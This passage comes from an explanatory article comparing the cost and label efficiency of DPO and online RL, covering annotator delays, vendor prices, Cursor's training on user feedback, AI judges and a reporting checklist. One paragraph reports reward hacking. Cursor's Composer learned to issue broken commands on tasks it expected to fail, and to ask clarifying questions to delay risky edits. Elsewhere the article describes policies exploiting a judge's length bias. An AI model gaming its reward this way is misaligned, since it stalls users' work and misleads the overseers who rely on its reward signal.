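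All methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ran for the same number of rounds, with two responses per prompt. The win rates below come from the same reward model that supplied the labels.

| Prompts | DPO after 3 rounds | DEPO after 2 rounds | DEPO after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompts | 72.5% | 68.9% | 74.1% |
| General prompts from AlpacaEval | 91.2% | 89.5% | 92.8% |

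Assuming steady progress between rounds, DEPO would match DPO's final win rate after about 2.7 rounds on the first set of prompts and 2.5 on the second, using 10% to 16% fewer labels. The gap was wider under the standard AlpacaEval 2.0 judge, where DEPO scored 41.6% and DPO 36.1%, but Zhang doesn't report the earlier rounds' scores needed to estimate how many labels that would save.

DEPO was compared with a stronger baseline, and it also had fewer opportunities to save labels. It updated the policy only twice during collection, and it had only two responses per prompt, so it could not choose which pair to have labelled. It needed little extra computing, because the summaries come from the reference model, which DPO has to run anyway. Other methods for choosing what to label fall in between, and Asghari and colleagues put their savings at two to five times.

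### Waiting for people

Real people take time to answer, and a live method has to wait for them in every round. Without any overlap between the stages, the elapsed time is

$$T=K\,(t_{\text{generate}}+t_{\text{label}}+t_{\text{update}})$$

where K is the number of rounds, and the other terms are the times needed in each round to generate responses, get them labelled and update the models. A method that uses few labels can still take a long time if it divides them among many rounds.

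If 50 annotators each need one minute per label, they can produce 200,000 labels in about 67 hours when all the responses are ready at the start. Collecting 20,000 labels live, in batches of 64, takes 313 rounds. In a full batch, everyone labels one pair, then 14 people label a second while the other 36 wait, so the batch takes two minutes. Labeling therefore takes about 10 hours in total, plus the time to generate responses and update the model.

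That assumes all 50 people are at their desks whenever a batch appears. The total rises quickly if they are not.

| Time for each batch to come back | Time for 313 batches |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10 hours |
| 13 minutes | 68 hours |
| 1 hour | 13 days |
| 1 day | 313 days |
| 1 week | 6 years |

Live feedback therefore takes longer to collect if each batch takes more than about 13 minutes, even though the live method needs only a tenth as many labels. Keeping 50 people on call would avoid the delay, but the team would have to pay them while they wait. In the two-minute example, annotators spend 36% of their paid time idle.

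Larger batches reduce the number of rounds. Twenty batches of 1,000 labels would take 20 days at one day per batch. The published results don't show how much of the tenfold saving would remain. Asghari and colleagues write that shorter rounds improve performance, but each round in their periodic version had 25,600 labels. A team that stopped at 20,000 labels would still be in its first round and would have received no live feedback.

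Another way to reduce waiting is to have people judge one batch while the policy trains on labels from the previous one. Ziegler and colleagues did this, which meant the policy trained on judgments of samples from a slightly earlier version of itself.

### Buying labels from a vendor

Paid labelling usually takes weeks. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data, which delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Teams may have to book annotators for maths or programming several weeks ahead. Teams use the early batches to refine the instructions, and discard a larger share of those labels than of later ones because of quality problems. They aim to see the data improving the model by the fourth or fifth week.

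This schedule allows about six rounds of live feedback, far fewer than 313. According to Lambert, Meta collected data for Llama 2 (2023) in 14 stages. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* reports a weekly schedule for Meta and Anthropic. If the 14 stages were also weekly, they took about three months.

Even at that pace, labels can arrive faster than a team's software can use them. Lambert warns that the training and evaluation systems must be ready before the first batch arrives, or the labels become outdated. A team whose model isn't improving may have to keep paying for labels on responses from a version it no longer trusts.

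Published prices for preference labels vary widely. *The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post, estimates $0.30 to $0.67 per preference pair, taking the higher figure from research published in 2024. Project management and quality checks cost extra. AfterQuery, a company that sells training data, cites estimates of several dollars for a high-quality comparison, and more for fields such as medicine and law. The company has an interest in describing good labels as expensive, but some comparisons also take much longer than others. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues paid less than a cent for each comparison of two short clips, which is much quicker work than reading two long answers to a medical question.

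| Price per label | 20,000 labels | 200,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| $0.67 | $13,400 | $134,000 |
| $5 (illustrative) | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

Lambert gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract. At these prices it would buy between 100,000 and 1.7 million labels.

Computing costs very little in comparison, at least for a model of this size. At 40% of an H100's maximum speed, the 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs estimated for predetermined feedback take about 25 GPU-hours, or $75 at the $3 per hour that Li assumes. At a tenth of that speed, they would cost $750. The live method's extra computing costs about 0.2 cents per label at the higher speed and 2 cents at the lower. A developer who pays people for judgments should therefore be willing to sample many more responses to save even a few labels.

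Reserving GPUs while waiting for people to label data can cost more than live feedback saves on labels. If a team kept eight GPUs reserved throughout 313 one-day rounds, it would pay for about 60,000 GPU-hours, or $180,000. The 180,000 labels it avoided would have cost about $121,000 at $0.67 each. To keep the savings, the team would have to release the GPUs between rounds or find other work for them.

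### Feedback from the users of a product

A company with a popular product can learn from its users' reactions instead of paying and booking people to give feedback. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this for the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Users accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, and Cursor trains the model on the acceptances and rejections.

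In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

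The training method needs user reactions to the current model, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and dismissed fewer bad ones.

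*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor had extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Composer edits files and runs commands, and the reward comes from what users do afterwards. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, computes an update and tests whether the new version is worse.

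In a comparison between randomly assigned groups of users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% sooner. These are Cursor's own figures, and the post doesn't give the number of users or the uncertainty in the differences.

At these speeds, 313 rounds would take 20 to 26 days for the suggestion model and 65 days for Composer. That is much faster than weekly contracts but much slower than the simulation, where answers are instant. Users' decisions account for only part of the delay. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the suggestion loop that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't accepted it within 10 seconds. This keeps each wait short, but suggestions that users would have accepted after more thought are counted as rejected. Most of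 a two-hour cycle must therefore go to releasing the model and gathering enough data.

The loops also use a lot of feedback. Cursor's suggestion model handled more than 400 million requests a day in 2025, or at least 25 million in 1.5 hours, although it shows a suggestion for only some of them. Asghari and colleagues, by contrast, updated their model after 64 labels. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal from users is noisy and requires large batches. A product with a few thousand users would need much longer to collect as much data as Cursor, so label efficiency matters for a smaller company even when the labels are free.

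User reactions can also reward the wrong behaviour. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. The reward also depended partly on the quality of edits, and Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Cursor's staff found this by monitoring how often the model edited code, and they changed the reward. This kind of monitoring and correction has to continue for as long as the model trains on live feedback, and counts of labels or GPU-hours don't include it.

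Both examples come from programming, where a user soon finds out whether a suggestion is useful. Most of Composer's users respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect that as models take on tasks that last several hours, feedback will become less frequent but more informative, because users will judge a finished result. For other aims of alignment, such as refusing dangerous requests, the user's reaction may be a poor guide.

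### AI judges in place of people

An AI judge removes most of the waiting. It can label a batch of 64 in seconds, so 313 rounds take roughly as long as an ordinary training run. Asghari and colleagues used such a judge to simulate a person, so their results apply more directly to live AI feedback than to live human feedback.

AI judges are also cheap. Singhal and colleagues paid $60 for 500 GPT-4 labels in 2024, or 12 cents each. *The Economics of Alignment* claims an elevenfold saving over human labels, which would put the price at about 6 cents. At that price, 200,000 labels cost $12,000, slightly less than 20,000 human labels at $0.67 each. A developer who trusts the judge therefore has less reason to limit the number of labels. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert says that data from models has displaced human data in much of this training since models as capable as GPT-4 became available, partly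 because it is cheap and quick to collect.

The main drawback of an AI judge is that it tends to repeat the same mistakes. A chapter summary on synthetic data from the publisher Manning gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. Averaging over many labels cancels out independent errors but not shared ones.

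For example, suppose a single human label differs from what most people prefer 30% of the time, and an AI judge's label differs 10% of the time because the judge favours long answers.

| Labels per pair, decided by majority | Human error | AI judge's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 16% | 10% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 15 | 5% | 10% |

With one label per pair, the AI judge is more accurate and cheaper than a human. Matching its accuracy takes nine human labels per pair, which cost about $6, compared with 6 cents for the AI judge. Adding more human labels reduces error further, but asking the same AI judge again doesn't. A reward model trained on many pairs with one human label each also partly averages out independent human errors.

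As with a reward model, the policy can learn to exploit a judge's bias. If the judge favors long answers, for example, the policy may write longer ones, and the judge then errs more often. New labels from the same judge will not correct this, but people who read the long answers during training can rate them lower. This correction is a major reason to use live human feedback.

Gains under one judge may also not appear under another. Singhal and colleagues trained chat models on labels from GPT-4 or a separate reward model, and their method raised scores from those same judges. They found no consistent relation between these gains and results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge. They suggest that the judges have different preferences.

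It is still uncertain how well AI labels replace human ones in practice. Lambert writes that the two perform about equally in academic studies, but that the leading AI companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders can't easily check who is right. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data and the methods they used to collect it.

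A developer can at least measure the problem on a sample. At $0.67 per label, having five people label each of 400 pairs would cost $1,340. Comparing their majority choices with the AI judge's would show whether the disagreements follow a pattern, such as a preference for length. The developer would need to repeat the check during training, because the policy's responses change and the judge may handle the new ones less well.

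## How papers report efficiency and what a fair claim needs

A method can save one resource by using more of another. For example, live feedback can reduce the number of labels needed by generating more responses for each label. Readers can judge this tradeoff only if the paper measures both resources, and few papers do. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed methods that make generating responses during training more efficient. For 67 of the 80 methods it compared, the papers quantified only one kind of gain.

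Gholipour and colleagues searched four databases for work published between January 2024 and September 2026 and screened 150 candidates. They kept work that changes the cost or amount of generation when reinforcement learning trains language models to reason. For each method they looked for two kinds of gain:

- A system gain means that the same responses take less time or hardware.
- A learning gain, which they call algorithmic, means that the policy reaches a given quality with fewer responses or updates, or a higher quality with the same number.

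They counted a gain only if the paper gave a number for it, so a statement that quality was "preserved" did not count. Fifty methods had figures for a system gain only, 17 for a learning gain only and 12 for both. One paper claimed a gain without quantifying it.

A method can look more efficient than it is when only time or only learning is reported. Of the 32 methods that overlap generation with training or make better use of hardware, 30 had no figure for learning, although training on responses from an older version of the policy can increase the number of updates it needs. Of the 17 methods that choose which prompts to train on, 12 had no figure for time. Kim and colleagues' timings showed that generating fewer responses does not shorten a step in proportion.

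These counts depend on how the reviewers read each paper. The reviewers credit Pilot-Commit, the method of Kim and colleagues, with only a learning gain, although its paper also reports step times 34% shorter than DAPO's. The true number of papers with both kinds of evidence may therefore be somewhat higher than 12. The review covers reasoning tasks, where a program usually checks the answer, so it does not count how often papers on preference training report labelling costs.

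### Why speedups from separate papers do not multiply

Twofold speedups reported in two different papers may not combine into a fourfold speedup, because both methods may save the same time. Suppose a training step takes 100 seconds, 50 of which are spent waiting for a few long responses. One method removes the wait by scheduling long responses better, and the other removes it by cutting them short. Either method alone reduces the step to 50 seconds, and so does using both, because the first leaves no waiting for the second to remove.

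Some methods also make each other less effective. In speculative decoding, a faster draft model proposes several tokens and the policy checks them in one pass. This speeds up generation most when the draft model resembles the current policy. Asynchronous training lets the two become less similar, so the policy rejects more of the proposed tokens.

Even without such interactions, the published ratios have different denominators. Gholipour and colleagues give several examples:

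- StreamRL, a training system, was up to 2.12 times as fast as the widely used framework veRL, but at most 1.41 times as fast as a baseline that its own developers built.
- DORA made generation up to 8.2 times as fast and the complete run 2.12 times as fast.
- The speedups reported for HybridFlow ranged from 1.53 to 20.57 across configurations of the same system.

To find out whether two methods combine well, a team needs four runs: the baseline, each method alone and both together. If the combined speedup is close to the product of the separate ones, the methods remove different inefficiencies. Gholipour and colleagues sorted the methods into seven families and found measurements of the added gain for only two of the 21 possible pairs. For one pair, a system called TailSieve was 1.67 times as fast as its baseline with better scheduling and 2.59 times as fast when speculative decoding was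 added, a further speedup of 1.55 times.

### Costs outside the headline figure

A FLOP total can omit operations that distinguish two methods. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, used GRPO to train models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to plan trips with tools such as flight search. The smaller model reached 90% of the larger one's peak score with 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, compared with 7.6 × 10²⁰ for the larger model, and the abstract describes it as up to 3.5 times more compute-efficient. According to an appendix, these totals cover only policy updates and exclude generating the trajectories and computing their probabilities under a reference model.

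Under the counting rules given earlier, including both would raise the totals by about two-thirds. If the two models' trajectories were about equally long, both totals would rise by the same proportion, so the comparison between the models would barely change.

Counting only policy updates would affect a comparison with an offline method. In the earlier worked example, GRPO needs six times as many operations as DPO on given pairs, but only four times as many under that count, because it leaves out GRPO's generation cost and DPO has none.

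The compute used for a single training run also leaves out the search for good settings. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, varied DPO's learning rate and its constant β on five Qwen3 models and three Llama models. The completed training and evaluation runs took about 11,849 H100 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,500 at $3 per hour. The study mapped many settings for research, so a developer tuning one model would pay far less, but the results show why some tuning is necessary.

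For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart. Elo is a rating scale on which the gap between two models predicts how often one beats the other, and a 295-point gap means the better model wins 84.5% of comparisons. DPO improved the model by 176 points, so the choice of settings mattered more than whether to use DPO. The worst settings left the model below its starting point.

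Copying settings from another project is risky because the best ones changed with the model's size and the training data. The test that needs the least compute is to pick the settings with the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs, but on average this gave a model about halfway between those from the best and worst settings. A developer therefore also has to generate and judge responses for each candidate configuration.

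Mahadik and colleagues found a way to search with less compute, because the ranking of settings was already informative after 20% to 30% of training. Running nine settings to 25% and finishing only the best would take the equivalent of 3 full runs instead of 9, plus evaluation. That is still three times the training compute of the run a typical paper describes.

### What MLPerf and AlgoPerf measure

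Two established benchmarks already solve part of the reporting problem. One is MLPerf Training, run by the industry group MLCommons, which measures how fast a system can train a model to a target quality (*Benchmark Suite Results*). MLCommons (2026) announced the results of the newest round, v6.0, in June 2026.

MLPerf is meant to compare computer systems. MLCommons (2025) describes the benchmarks as full system tests of models, software and hardware together. For GPT-OSS 20B, a new test in v6.0, MLCommons (2026) lets participants tune only the batch size, learning rate and learning rate warmup. It also removed sources of random variation, such as inconsistent initialization, so that differences in scores come from the system.

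AlgoPerf, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), compares training algorithms instead. Every participant trains the same models on the same hardware, and the score depends on the time taken to reach each target. The scoring procedure also favours algorithms that are easy to tune. The current version, described in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026), has nine tasks and uses four A100 GPUs.

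AlgoPerf has two rules for tuning. Under one, participants declare a range of settings before testing, and the organizers try a sample of those settings on each task. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) explains that they repeat this search five times, take the best time from each and use the median as the score, so that one lucky search cannot decide the result. Under the other rule, a single configuration has to work on all nine tasks, and any tuning during training counts toward the measured time.

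In the latest results, for 13 entries under the second rule, rankings depended heavily on details. The winning algorithm was written in PyTorch, a software framework. A version of it in another framework, JAX, missed the top three and reached the target on a different set of tasks. Relaxing all the targets by 12% moved another algorithm, Muon, from sixth place to first.

Neither AlgoPerf nor MLPerf can show whether DPO or online RL is more efficient. AlgoPerf fixes the dataset and loss for each task, which are what alignment methods change, so it could compare two optimizers for DPO but not DPO with GRPO. NVIDIA's summary of its MLPerf v6.0 results lists seven tests, none of them for reinforcement learning or preference training.

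Alignment also lacks an equally stable target. A benchmark can compute a language model's prediction error on fixed text, but whether people prefer a model's answers depends on the judges and the prompts. Neither time-to-target score measures how many human labels a method used.

### A reporting protocol

Gholipour and colleagues propose a checklist of eight facts to report with an efficiency claim, including the baseline, the hardware, which part of the run was timed and the evidence on quality. They recommend measuring the GPU-hours needed to reach a target quality. For preference training, the checklist also needs to cover human labels, waiting time and reusable data.

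An engineering study, *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (Yang and Wang, 2026), shows how far such details can change a result. It retested a model that designs stiff structures. Published timings implied that the model was 134 times as fast as conventional software. On a single machine the ratio was 78.6, and with an efficient version of the conventional software it was 18.6. The ratio fell to 3.47 when Yang and Wang stopped the conventional software as soon as its design was as stiff as the model's. They chose that stopping point after the runs, which gives the conventional software its best case.

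A fair claim about an alignment method should cover eight points:

1. **State what the method saves.** Time, money, FLOPs, samples and labels can give different rankings. In NVIDIA's MLPerf results, DeepSeek-V3 trained in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs and GPT-OSS 20B in 7.43 minutes on 512. The first run was shorter but used about 276 GPU-hours, compared with 63.
2. **List the activities inside the accounting boundary.** The list should cover generating data, labelling, training any reward model, tuning, policy training and evaluation. Exclusions belong next to the claim, because many readers never reach the appendix.
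3. **Set a common quality target before training.** Otherwise a method can look fast because it stopped at a worse model. The test should be separate from the reward model used in training, which the policy may have learned to exploit. A performance curve shows whether another target would change the ranking.
4. **Describe the hardware and software.** Readers need the type and number of GPUs and the software versions to tell a better algorithm from a better implementation. Both methods should run on efficient code.
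5. **Give both methods equal tuning effort.** Authors know their own method best and can easily tune it more. "Equal" needs a definition, since the same number of trials gives more GPU-hours to the more expensive method, while the same GPU-hours give it fewer trials.
6. **Repeat the runs and show the spread.** Two runs of the same method can take different times to reach a target. The spread across random seeds shows whether a gap between methods is larger than this variation.
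7. **State how many runs share each dataset.** The amortized cost can favour a different method from the full cost. Giving both lets readers substitute their own number of runs.
8. **Report human time in two ways.** Labeller hours determine the pay, while the delay until labels arrive determines when training can continue. The report should also state whether GPUs remained reserved during the delay.

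### An invented comparison of DPO and online RL

Suppose a team wants to train a chatbot with 8 billion parameters to reach a 60% win rate against the starting model on 1,000 held-out prompts, as scored by an AI judge not used in training. The team compares DPO with GRPO, which uses a reward model trained on human preferences. Both methods use human feedback collected in advance.

The team collects labels in steps of 6,000. GRPO first reaches the target with 12,000 labels, and DPO with 30,000. Each label takes a minute and costs $0.67, and 25 labellers work at once, in shifts around the clock. All computing runs on the same eight H100s with the same software. Each GPU costs $3 per hour, and the team releases the GPUs while people label.

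The team tries eight settings for each method, one after another, and repeats the best with two more seeds. The totals below cover what it takes to produce one model, so they exclude the repeats and the runs with fewer labels, which served only the comparison. Figures in brackets show the range across the three seeds.

| Meter | DPO | Online RL | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 30,000 | 12,000 | Online RL |
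| Labeller hours | 500 | 200 | Online RL |
| GPU-hours to generate responses for labelling | 8 | 4 | Online RL |
| GPU-hours to train the reward model | 0 | 8 | DPO |
| GPU-hours to train the policy at the best setting | 24 (22–27) | 96 (80–118) | DPO |
| GPU-hours for the other seven settings | 168 | 672 | DPO |
| GPU-hours for evaluation | 16 | 16 | Equal |
| Total GPU-hours | 216 | 796 | DPO |
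| Elapsed hours, including labelling | 47 | 107.5 | DPO |
| Total cost | $20,700 | $10,400 | Online RL |

The strongest claim this table permits is:

In this setup, online RL reached a 60% win rate with 12,000 human labels, while DPO needed more than 24,000. At $0.67 per label and $3 per GPU-hour, online RL cost half as much as DPO with 30,000 labels, but it used 3.7 times as many GPU-hours and took 2.3 times as long, counting labelling and eight settings for each method.

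The fourfold figure for DPO's speed is the average ratio for a single training run, and across the seeds the ratio could be anywhere from three to more than five. The table does not support the claim that DPO is four times as fast or the claim that online RL is more efficient.

Which method costs less depends on the price of labels. Online RL costs $1,740 more in computing but needs 18,000 fewer labels, so it is cheaper only if a label costs more than about 10 cents. With an AI judge at 6 cents per label, DPO would be cheaper.

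The comparison also depends on how many models the team trains on the same labels. If the team tunes each model separately, DPO has the lower cost per model from the seventh model onward, provided the stored responses still work for the later models.

### A minimum version for small laboratories

A small laboratory could object that it cannot afford to run eight settings and three seeds for every method. In the invented comparison, these runs alone would take 240 GPU-hours for DPO and 960 for online RL, or $3,600 in total. A standard that only rich companies could meet would keep useful work out of the literature.

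However, most of the protocol is record-keeping, which needs almost no extra computing. Cloud bills and job logs already contain the GPU-hours of every run, including failed ones, and training software often times each stage. For example, NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* for its reinforcement learning software defines tokens per second per GPU separately for training, generation and copying weights.

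A minimum report could consist of:

- the type and number of GPUs, the software versions and the total GPU-hours, including discarded runs
- the number of labels, who or what gave them, and where the responses came from
- a list of the costs left out
- quality at several saved checkpoints, measured by the same test for both methods
- the number of settings and seeds tried for each method, even if it is one

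The laboratory could also tune on a smaller scale by running three settings for each method to 25% of training and finishing only the best, which takes the equivalent of 1.5 full runs per method. In the invented comparison, this would take 36 GPU-hours for DPO and 144 for online RL, and would cost $540 in total, plus evaluation.

The evidence for choosing settings from short runs comes from DPO. Doing so is riskier for online RL, where Khatri and colleagues found that a slow start can lead to a better model. The laboratory should therefore say that it chose its settings this way.

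A paper that uses one seed per method should limit its claim to what happened in those runs, for example: "In one run of each method on two A100s, with three settings tried, DPO reached the target in 30 GPU-hours and GRPO in 110. Both used a public dataset, whose cost is not included." Another team with the same dataset and similar hardware could use this to plan a budget, but would not know how much of the gap came from chance.
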